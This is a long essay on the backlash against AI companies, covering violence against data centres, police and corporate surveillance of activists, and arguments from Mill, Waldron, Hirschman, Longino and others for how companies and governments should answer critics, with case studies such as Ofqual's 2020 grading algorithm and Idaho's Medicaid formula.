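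Evidence from actual politics is less encouraging for radicals. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied the violent protests that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Rain kept people off the streets in some places, and because the weather had nothing to do with politics, he could estimate the effect of the violence by comparing wet areas with dry ones. He estimated that it moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. This finding may not apply to an attack by one man, which is very different from a riot after an assassination, or to the voters of 2026. But campaigners who need a majority in Congress have good reason to fear violence on their own side, which makes it less plausible that they want it.

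### "Anti-tech extremism"

Police had started to watch for this kind of violence before the firebomb. Late in 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center in Philadelphia where local, state and federal agencies pool information, sent other law enforcement agencies a bulletin about opposition to data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the center's officials thought violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centres with physical or cyber attacks.

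In the bulletin, which The Intercept (2026) published in June, officials noted that white supremacists were agitating against data centres online. It is reasonable for police to know this. The officials also cited a meme on a local Facebook account whose author felt "morally obligated to sabotage AI data center infrastructure", and said that commenters had discussed a proposed Amazon data centre as a potential target. Reporters found other copies of the meme that were unconnected to any particular building. A comment that names a real site may deserve a closer look, but a joke shared all over the country is very weak evidence of a plan. A police spokesman told The Intercept that the center "recognizes and respects the rights of individuals to lawfully express opinions".

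The magazine WIRED then obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports by the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers. Its article *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows* describes one in which New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau wrote that disruption from AI over the next five years might lead to large protests, civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* presents anti-tech extremism as a category that federal agencies use. That may overstate it, since WIRED did not find the term in any public guide from Homeland Security or the FBI.

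The category "anti-tech extremism" has the same fault as the label "anti-technology", which covers both a follower of Theodore Kaczynski and a neighbour who wants a quieter generator. Such a broad category is even riskier in police work than in debate, because an analyst looking for early signs of extremism will find apparent signs at ordinary zoning hearings. WIRED connects the new reports with a September 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism, which named hostility to capitalism as one of the views behind political violence. An officer who reads that memorandum alongside a warning about unrest over AI could easily decide to open a file on a trade unionist for carrying a placard.

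In 2012 a bipartisan Senate investigation concluded that intelligence from fusion centers was often shoddy, sometimes endangered civil liberties and mostly had nothing to do with terrorism. Federal rules already set a better standard for criminal intelligence databases that receive certain federal funds. These databases may not hold information about someone's political views unless it relates directly to criminal conduct and there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved. If police applied that rule to information about opponents of AI, they would keep a threat against a named building but delete a meme that only expresses a political view.

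### Private monitoring by AI companies

Companies have their own reasons to worry. SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, paid his private security firm $4 million in 2025, twice as much as in 2023, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*. Private intelligence firms have responded to this demand by selling threat reports about data centre opponents, some of which Boguslaw (2026), a reporter for The American Prospect, obtained. One firm, RANE Network, had sent a product offer to the federal energy regulator. Boguslaw thought the firms were more interested in the danger to their clients' profits than in why people were angry.

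Boguslaw also examined Anthropic's security work, using a job advertisement and a podcast interview with two of its security managers. One manager said that a contractor, Samdesk, had warned the company that a protest would start earlier than planned. Staff had an hour to find another route for an executive and bring him in through a service entrance. His colleague said that the aim was to move from reacting to incidents to "predictive and preventative" work. The advertisement was for a specialist to investigate threats including terrorism, crime and "activism".

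Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic did not answer his questions, but in July it had told The Wall Street Journal that it tracked people whose behaviour worried it so that it could notice early when someone was becoming more dangerous. Its security team had already been tracking several of the people it reported to the police.

After April 2026, an AI company would be negligent if it did not try to learn who was threatening its staff, and finding out when a public protest begins harms nobody. People who threaten executives often do so more than once, so it makes sense to keep a record. The problem is the word "activism" in the advertisement. An activist who organises a lawful march may be a nuisance to Anthropic, but she is no more a security threat than a journalist who asks awkward questions, and she has no way to find out what is in her file or correct it.

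One Claude user's case shows how difficult the judgement can be. The man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights", and Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police. He told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Ignoring such a message would be irresponsible, whatever the Supreme Court decided about Watts. Anthropic then refused to show the police the messages, citing its policy. Boguslaw sees this as accusing someone and withholding the proof. The refusal could also protect users, if Anthropic would have given the messages to officers with a warrant. Either way, the police had to decide how to treat the man based on the account of the company he had allegedly threatened.

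Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes a legal expert who expects such reports to multiply. The expert said that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure "to over-disclose", even though they know that some of the people they name are harmless. The incentives do favor over-reporting, because a company faces a scandal if it fails to report a future attacker but usually faces no consequences for reporting someone harmless. Publishing the number of reports each year, and how many led to a charge, would help outsiders see whether companies are over-reporting.

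### The push to share information

Some groups want the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, as it does dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, argues that other essential services increasingly depend on AI, which gives attackers more ways in. It wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure and name a lead agency. It also wants Congress to fund sharing information about threats and let the executive set minimum security standards. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 had already proposed a centre where companies and agencies would share this information.

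In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw cites anonymous sources who say the designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of individual critics. ARI's stated reasons are about protecting AI systems from attack. Boguslaw also counts ARI among "AI's boosters", which is misleading because its president, Brad Carson, helped found Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies.

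His worry is still reasonable, because the power to share information can last longer than the purpose Congress granted it for. Details of a software flaw or an intruder's methods help every company defend itself and don't reveal anyone's opinions, but the same channel could also carry lists of people who have spoken against data centres. A company's private file on an activist could then become a police file in another state, and a vague bulletin from Philadelphia could reach the developer whom its subjects are opposing. Congress could prevent much of this by limiting the exchange to technical information, crimes and specific threats, and by letting people challenge what it holds about them. President Trump's threats against "traitors" who oppose data centres, and the Justice Department's notice on foreign agents two days later, are good reasons to write those limits into the law that created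 the exchange rather than leave them to officials' discretion.

There is also a practical argument for restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told reporters that governments have a chance to act early while avoiding the mistakes they made with other kinds of extremism. AlterNet reports that researchers fear mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could push more of them towards violence. That prediction is hard to test, but surveillance could also deprive the police of their best informants. Other members of Stop AI, who knew its co-founder and were frightened by what he said, warned the police about him. Activists who think the police regard all of them as potential terrorists will be slower to give such warnings.

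## The arguments for welcoming criticism, and their limits

A company that tolerates its critics doesn't sue them or keep files on them, but it can still ignore everything they say. Welcoming criticism also means making complaints easy to deliver, answering them, and sometimes changing a plan because of them. This takes time and money, so a company or a government may fairly ask why it should bother.

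There are four main arguments for welcoming criticism. Critics find errors. People exposed to a risk deserve a say in it. A political order needs opponents whom it treats as mistaken, not as enemies. And people whose complaints have no effect tend to leave or escalate. These arguments don't support listening to everyone forever, and some apply better to governments than to companies.

### Critics find errors

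John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of the first argument in *On Liberty* (1859). Nobody is infallible, so an opinion that people want to suppress may be true. More often, he thought, it contains part of the truth and the accepted opinion contains another part. Even a completely false opinion is worth hearing, because people who never have to defend their own view forget the reasons for it.

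Mill was arguing against censorship, and a company that ignores its critics hasn't censored them. His argument gives the company a reason to listen only if outsiders notice errors that the staff miss. This is plausible for AI companies, whose employees have similar training and often own shares that might lose value if the next model came out late.

AI companies pay "red teams" to try to make a model misbehave before its release, much as the Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a proposed saint. Mill admired that custom, but he thought people also had to hear objections "from persons who actually believe them". A red team may discover that a model will explain how to make a poison, but it is unlikely to report that the company should stop building models.

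Criticism spreads errors as well as correcting them, and Mill called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood. The argument for welcoming criticism requires only that critics find enough serious errors to justify the effort of listening. Whether they do will vary. For example, the first ten complaints about a new product are probably more useful than the ten-thousandth complaint about an old one.

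Mill also wrote that people correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Safety-motivated critics think that if a superintelligent system went wrong, the experience would come too late to help anyone. If they are right, people have to find the errors in advance through discussion, which makes objections more valuable. The critics' own proposals need the same scrutiny. A mistaken ban would be hard to recognise from experience, because nobody can identify the patients whom an unbuilt system would have cured.

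### What happened in 43 disputes

The study by Pi and colleagues allows a rough test of whether critics find errors. It examines contestation, meaning an explicit demand made of an identifiable company or authority about an AI system or project. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", which gave 296 results, and added cases from two earlier academic studies and the news. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates.

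The researchers kept a case only if identifiable people had taken concrete action and made specific demands, which excluded manifestos, scholarly critiques and general arguments online. They stopped at 43 cases, when new ones no longer added anything about who complained, how institutions responded or what happened next. One researcher classified every case and two others each checked half. The three disagreed about 12, mostly because the first had missed some evidence, and settled those by finding more evidence.

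Institutions responded in six main ways.

| Response | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada said its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer |
| Denying or playing down the harm | An executive at an American eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | The charity suspended the chatbot after others confirmed that it gave harmful advice |
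| Restricting who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, said an Illinois privacy law did not cover a firm based in New York | A court rejected the argument |
| Justifying the algorithm | Arkansas officials called software that set hours of home care "much more objective" than human assessors | The state replaced it after losing in court |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Houston's school district would not let teachers examine the secret formula that scored them | The district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who couldn't challenge them |
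| Conceding a little, or later | Amazon appealed against a French fine for intrusive monitoring of warehouse workers, and continued the monitoring | Unresolved |

In several of these cases the critics were right and the institution had denied it, which supports Mill. But finding an error did not ensure that anyone fixed it. Pi and colleagues identified five factors that shaped the outcome:

- whether critics could trace a tangible harm to a particular decision;
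- whether they formed a visible coalition;
- whether the institution could change course cheaply, which usually meant having an alternative ready;
- whether a court or regulator could enforce a change;
- how the critics framed the problem.

The five do not include being right, although well-documented harm comes close. For example, New Zealand's health service dropped a tool that took ethnicity into account when ranking patients for surgery, as its critics wanted, even though a review had found the tool ethically justifiable. It isn't clear that the critics had found an error.

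Two cases show how much the other factors matter. In 2020, when the pandemic had closed exam halls, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set A-level grades, which decide university places. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results and marked down nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. State schools suffered most. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students protested and threatened to sue, and within days the government accepted the teachers' grades instead.

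The students could see the harm on their results slips, they knew who was responsible, and the teachers' grades were ready to use. Critics might also have found the fault months earlier. In April the Royal Statistical Society had proposed two experts to help check the method, but they would not sign a confidentiality agreement that they thought would stop them commenting in public for years. The share of A-levels awarded one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to 38%, which suggests that the teachers' grades that replaced the original results were too generous.

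Idaho took much longer to deal with an error. The state used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2012 after the formula cut people's budgets. Idaho called the formula a trade secret, but the lawyers eventually learned that officials had discarded about two thirds of their records when building it because the data were so poor. A settlement in 2017 required the state to replace the formula. In March 2025 a court held the health department in contempt for its delays, and the replacement was still incomplete in 2026.

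Critics found a serious error in both cases. The British government could correct its error in a weekend because it had a substitute that everyone understood, while Idaho had no substitute ready and could put off a correction.

Abandonment of a system or project is among the outcomes in 16 of the study's 43 cases (37%), but the sample can't show how often critics succeed, because Pi and colleagues chose publicly visible disputes and took some cases from research on systems that institutions had already dropped. Their list would rarely include a problem that a company quietly fixed after one email, or a complaint that everybody ignored. The study shows that outsiders sometimes find serious errors that an institution has denied, but not how many baseless complaints somebody would have to read to find each good one.

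The study is discouraging for safety-motivated critics. The 2023 pause letter and the hunger strike outside Anthropic both produced little or no response. Pi and colleagues suggest that the letter failed because the harm lay in the future, so nobody could point to a victim, and because the demand threatened the industry's main business. Companies therefore have the least incentive to correct the kind of error that most worries these critics.

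### A say for people exposed to a risk

The second argument is that people whom AI companies put in danger deserve a say, even if they never find an error. Someone who puts another person in serious danger ought to be able to justify it to that person, and can't do so without hearing their objections. AI companies expose people to dangers they haven't accepted, such as gas turbine exhaust or, if safety-motivated critics are right, extinction.

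The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, gives a political basis for welcoming criticism. He calls participation in making the laws "the right of rights", a phrase from William Cobbett, the journalist who wrote to the Luddites. Waldron thinks that recognising someone's rights expresses confidence that they can think responsibly about how their own interests relate to other people's. On this view, residents don't need expertise in hydrology to speak about their town's water.

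Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, made the best objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four men, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Being affected by a decision, even deeply, doesn't always entitle a person to take part in it.

The example works because the woman owes none of the men a marriage. People do have a claim on others not to kill them or poison their air, so a company that might do either needs a better answer than "this is our decision". Nozick's objection works better against some other complaints. A novelist who loses readers to machine-written books suffers a real loss, but authors have never had a right to their readers. If she has a claim, it is because the company used her work.

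Having a say also has to mean less than having a veto. Drivers impose a small risk on every pedestrian they pass, and nobody could drive if each pedestrian had to agree. Pedestrians still have a say, because they can vote for the people who set speed limits and can sue a driver who injures them. Most of them also benefit from other people's driving. Laws on frontier AI could work similarly, but so far they give people much less control over the labs than traffic laws give them over drivers. Patients who would benefit from faster progress deserve a say too, which is another reason no single group can have a veto.

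### Opponents who are mistaken, not enemies

The founders of the United States did not expect to need an organised opposition. *The Idea of a Party System* (Hofstadter, 1969) describes how they disliked parties, and how the country only gradually accepted that people who tried to remove a government could be loyal to the state. In 1798, when war with France seemed likely, the governing Federalists suspected their Republican opponents of serving the French and made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government. A court jailed Matthew Lyon, a Republican congressman from Vermont, under this law, and voters re-elected him while he was in prison.

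The Republicans won the next presidential election, and the Federalists gave up power peacefully. In his 1801 inaugural address, which the History News Network quotes, Thomas Jefferson said that "every difference of opinion is not a difference of principle".

The argument for a legitimate opposition is that every government makes mistakes, so citizens need a peaceful way to correct or replace it. Leaders will give up power only if they expect their successors to let them compete again, and successors who see their opponents as enemies won't. Kirshner (2016) describes further benefits in *Legitimate Opposition, Ostracism, and the Law of Democracy in Ancient Athens*. Rivals have a reason to expose misrule, people with a grievance can try to change policy, and everyone learns how widespread the discontent is.

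One of his examples is the city of Mytilene, which rebelled against Athens in 428 BC. The Athenians voted to kill all its men and enslave the women and children. Many had second thoughts overnight, so they debated again the next day and narrowly reversed the decision. A ship carrying the new orders arrived just in time. If the Athenians had treated anyone who questioned the first vote as a friend of the rebels, they would have carried out the massacre.

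This argument counts heavily against President Trump's description of data centre opponents as traitors who please China. His description closely resembles what the Federalists said about Republicans and France. Critics should meet the same standard. A campaigner who calls every engineer at a frontier lab an enemy of humanity makes it harder for those engineers to change their minds or to support her in public.

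But this argument applies much better to presidents, legislators and candidates than to companies. OpenAI is not a government, and most of its critics aren't trying to replace its managers. Kirshner reserves the term "legitimate opposition" for people who seek official power through regular, peaceful competition, which would exclude people protesting outside an office. A company can treat a critic as a nuisance without endangering democracy. The danger grows when the company asks the government to act against the critic, or spends enough on elections to decide who governs.

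People also disagree about opponents who reject the political order itself. Hofstadter thought a democracy needed a "constitutional consensus", which Partisan Review (1998) explains as a shared understanding that the opposition opposes certain policies, not the regime. Anti-Tech Resistance, which wants to dismantle industrial society, might well fail that test. In *The Principle of Loyal Opposition*, Waldron (2011) rejects any such test and argues that people should regard opposition parties as loyal as far as possible, whatever constitutional changes they want.

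According to Kirshner, the Athenians of the fifth century BC tried to stop anyone from becoming too powerful, rather than penalising political competitors for their ideas. They did this partly through ostracism, a vote that sent a citizen away for ten years even if he had done nothing wrong. The concern behind ostracism is still useful, though nobody should revive the practice. An Athenian would probably have worried more about a political fund with $125 million, or a company that might soon control a superintelligence, than about a few dozen people who hate machines.

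Waldron's rule seems the best one for critics of AI, with a limit on their methods instead of their beliefs. A group that hopes to persuade people to give up electricity should have the same freedom to argue as a group that wants quieter generators. If the first group starts planning to cut power lines, the police can act because of the plan.

### When complaints go nowhere

The fourth argument comes from Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, or leaving and complaining. If an organisation ignores complaints, the people who can leave will do so, and it loses critics who might have helped it improve. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he described how Nigeria's state railway kept giving poor service even after lorries began to compete with it. The customers who cared most about service switched to lorries, and the railway no longer had to listen to them. It had little reason to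 worry about the lost income because the government covered its losses.

The same thing could happen to a frontier lab if researchers who worry about safety resign whenever managers ignore them. Someone who lives next to a data centre has fewer options, because her house may be hard to sell. Nobody can leave a world that contains a dangerous superintelligence. People who can't leave and can't get an answer may give up, or they may escalate by going to court, blocking a gate or doing something worse. Hirschman's book says less about escalation than about leaving, so this claim needs support from other sources.

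The Luddites give this argument some support, since Parliament had banned the unions through which they might have bargained. Pi and colleagues found that people who were blocked in one way often tried another. When Idaho refused to reveal its formula, for example, the plaintiffs escalated peacefully, arguing successfully that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts.

One possible objection to this argument is that it rewards threats. If companies listen because they fear what angry people might do, the angriest people will get the most attention. Openness may also encourage protest. The political scientist Peter Eisinger compared protests in dozens of American cities in 1968 and found some evidence that they were most common where local government was partly open and partly closed, since people there had both a grievance and some hope of success. And someone in a psychosis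 may attack a company however well it responds to criticism.

The best reply is that a channel for complaints should be open to everyone on the same terms, so that nobody gains by being frightening. An increase in peaceful protest is not a failure. But a deeper weakness in the argument is that a company could prevent trouble by only pretending to listen. In an experiment published in 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work towards a target. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and others not at all. The students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who commented too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who could not comment.

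A hearing that changes nothing may still calm people, at least until they notice that nothing has changed. A company that listens only to avoid trouble has no reason to offer anything more. The stronger reasons for letting critics influence decisions are that they may be right and that people in danger deserve a say.

### What welcoming requires

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, the philosopher Helen Longino sets out four conditions for giving criticism a real hearing. She developed them for scientific communities, where criticism has to be able to change what people believe.

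- **Venues.** There are recognised places to criticise.
- **Uptake.** People respond to criticism and change their views or methods when it is good.
- **Public standards.** Critics and those they criticise can appeal to the same aims, methods and ethical rules, which are themselves open to criticism.
- **Tempered equality of authority.** An argument counts for what it is worth, whoever makes it, with some allowance for differences in knowledge.

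A developer can tolerate criticism without welcoming it. Suppose it holds one public meeting about a data centre and gives each resident three minutes to speak. The meeting is a venue for criticism, but a poor one. There is no uptake, because nobody writes down the objections. The two sides have no shared standard, because the developer reports the average noise over 24 hours while the residents care about the loudest moments at night. The developer's engineer speaks for an hour, and the chairman won't let a resident play the recordings she made outside a similar building.

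The company could do better at little expense. Before the meeting, it could agree with residents to measure noise at night. It could also pay for an engineer of the residents' choice, since they may not be able to judge a technical report without one. Afterwards, it could publish its answer to each distinct objection and say what it had changed. For some objections it would change nothing and explain why, which still counts as uptake.

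Critics can fail these conditions too. A campaign group that deletes corrections from its web page shows no uptake of criticism. A group that demands safety data from a company but won't say how it reached its own figures isn't applying a shared standard.

Longino adds that a community can debate freely and still miss an assumption that all its members share, so she wants criticism from outside as well. At a frontier lab the shared assumption may be that someone will build superintelligence anyway, and at a safety organisation it may be that experts' guesses about extinction are informative. Longino thinks people should hold an assumption with less confidence once someone has shown that it is open to doubt, but they need not abandon it unless it conflicts with the evidence or with their other commitments.

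Her conditions are hardest to meet when the two sides want different things. Scientists in the same field mostly want to explain the same phenomena. A developer and a town's residents may agree on how to measure noise but still disagree about whether the town should have a data centre, and no shared method will settle that disagreement.

In such disputes, critics may need some power as well as a hearing. *The Loyal Opposition* (2014), a Yale Law Journal essay, argues that a permanent minority can have the rights to speak and vote and still lose every time. A dissenter with only those rights may speak truth "to power, not with it". The essay's remedy is local government, because people who are outnumbered nationally may hold a majority on a town council and can govern there.

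The local moratoria on data centres work this way, but a town can't protect itself from a model that a company trains elsewhere.

### The cost of answering everyone

The most practical argument against welcoming criticism is that answering it takes time. Suppose a city receives 3,000 letters about a data centre. At half an hour each, individual replies would take one person 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. But if the letters raise only 30 distinct points, and each takes a day to answer properly, one person could answer every point in six weeks.

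Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, argue that dissent can damage knowledge when critics keep making an argument after someone has refuted it. Their main example is Michael Mann, one of three scientists who published the "hockey stick" graph of rising temperatures in the northern hemisphere. Two critics, neither of them a climate scientist, attacked the graph, first with the wrong version of the data and then with a method that threw out an important pattern as if it were noise. Other scientists soon found the faults, but a newspaper praised the critics, and in 2005 a congressman used the newspaper's report to demand Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann had to hire lawyers, and called the demands "a major time sink".

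Biddle and Leuschner think such dissent slows research by forcing scientists to answer the same bad objections and by frightening others away from the subject. A bad argument against Einstein's theory of relativity does no such damage, because no powerful industry would gain from spreading it. They don't rely on the critics' motives, which are hard to prove and may be mixed even in good scientists. Instead they propose that dissent from a conclusion is harmful if it meets all of these conditions:

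1. Wrongly rejecting the conclusion would probably have severe consequences beyond science.
2. The research behind the dissent breaks established standards.
3. It avoids risks to producers at the public's expense.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, illustrates the second and third conditions. In one review, 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked the chemical to harm, and none of the industry-funded studies did. Some industry researchers had used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates. Using that strain protected the manufacturers by making a false alarm less likely, but it made a real danger easier to miss. The choice also broke the ordinary rule that a test animal should be able to show the effect under study.

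The conditions give very different results for Karen Hao's original figure for the water use of a data centre in Chile and for an omission by Cruise, a company that ran driverless taxis. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise reported the accident to California regulators, it left out the dragging. It later recalled its cars to change their software, and admitted that it had also filed a false report with federal investigators.

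| Condition | Hao's original water figure | Cruise's account of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion at issue | The data centre would not use vastly more water than the town | The car was dangerous after a collision |
| 1. Wrongly rejecting it would be severe | Doubtful: the area might lose an investment | Met: other pedestrians might be injured |
| 2. The work breaks established standards | Met: the units did not match | Met: it left out the most important fact |
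| 3. It avoids risks to producers at the public's expense | Not met: the error made the company look worse | Met: it protected Cruise's permit |
| 4. The risks fall on different people | Mostly met | Met |

Cruise's account had the effect Biddle and Leuschner fear, though applying their idea here stretches it a little because the account was not scientific research. For a few weeks, people responsible for road safety knew less than they needed to because the company had protected itself.

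Hao's figure fails the third condition, but so would almost any exaggerated warning about a company, however careless, because that condition is about protecting producers. The test is therefore much better at identifying harmful claims by companies than by their critics. Biddle and Leuschner say that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a claim can fail them and still do harm. A fairer third condition would be that the work avoids risks to the side its author favours at other people's expense. Suppose a campaigner used faulty data to claim that a program for reading scans was killing patients, and hospitals stopped using it when it was in fact saving lives. Her claim would meet all four conditions if the third were revised this way.

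*On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a reply to Biddle and Leuschner, offers a simpler test that also treats both sides alike. It argues that dissent does damage through skewed research combined with effective publicity, and that neither a hidden agenda nor severe consequences are necessary. By this test, the water figure could have become harmful if Hao had defended it after learning of the mistake. She corrected it instead, which roughly distinguishes her error from a campaign of doubt.

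Calling dissent harmful is a reason to stop writing new answers to it, but not to ban it. A company can publish one careful reply and refer people to it until someone brings new evidence. An outside body, or just a public list of objections and answers, lets other people check that the objection has been raised before.

The burden of answering also depends on who has to answer. A frontier lab with thousands of employees can easily spare someone to reply to critics. OpenAI's subpoenas to small nonprofits, like the congressman's letter to Mann, made demands of people with fewer resources to respond.

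### A sincere, rude, partly mistaken critic with a rival's money

The same critic often gives people good reasons both to listen and to stop listening. Imagine a retired nurse who runs a small patients' group. An AI company provides half its budget, which she discloses on the group's website but not in her reports. She tests a rival company's medical chatbot by pretending to be a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She reports, and believes, that the chatbot failed to tell her to go to hospital in 30 of 100 conversations, that the company knew this and hid it, and that its chief executive is a murderer.

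The company reads her transcripts and finds that in 12 of the 30 failures she forgot to mention the symptoms that should have alerted the chatbot. That leaves 18 failures in 88 fair tests, or about one in five. The company advertises that the chatbot misses fewer than one emergency in 20.

She is acting within the law, sincere, and right about some things but not others, so asking whether she is a "legitimate critic" isn't very useful. It is easier to assess her claims one at a time.

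The company should answer publicly and quickly for the 18 failures, even if the transcripts had arrived anonymously, because people with sepsis may be using the chatbot that night. The rival's money is a good reason to ask whether she ran other conversations and left them out, but the company should check the ones she published without delay.

The accusation of a cover-up is different, because she offers no evidence and asks people to trust her. The company should say when it first learned of the problem. Beyond that, it is up to her to support the accusation or withdraw it.

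Nobody has to respond to being called a murderer. If the nurse shouts it at a public meeting, the chairman can ask her to stop and have her removed if she refuses. But the insult doesn't excuse the company from considering the transcripts. Mill thought that abuse from the stronger side of a dispute does more damage because it frightens people into silence. If a spokesman calls her a rival's puppet on television, other nurses who have noticed the same fault but have no rival backing them may not speak up.

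She should also correct her figure from 30 in 100 to 18 in 88 as prominently as she published the first one, and name her funder in the report itself. If she keeps repeating the old figure, the company can point to its earlier reply and say no more, but if she brings ten new failures, it should read them.

She isn't entitled to see everything she asks for. The company could reasonably refuse to show her how it trained the chatbot, since she might pass the information to its competitor. It could let an independent tester examine the system instead, and publish what the tester finds. Being right about the 18 failures also doesn't give her a greater say than other patients in how hospitals use AI.

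The company may never like her, and she may never apologise. It should still fix the chatbot, and warn its users until it has.
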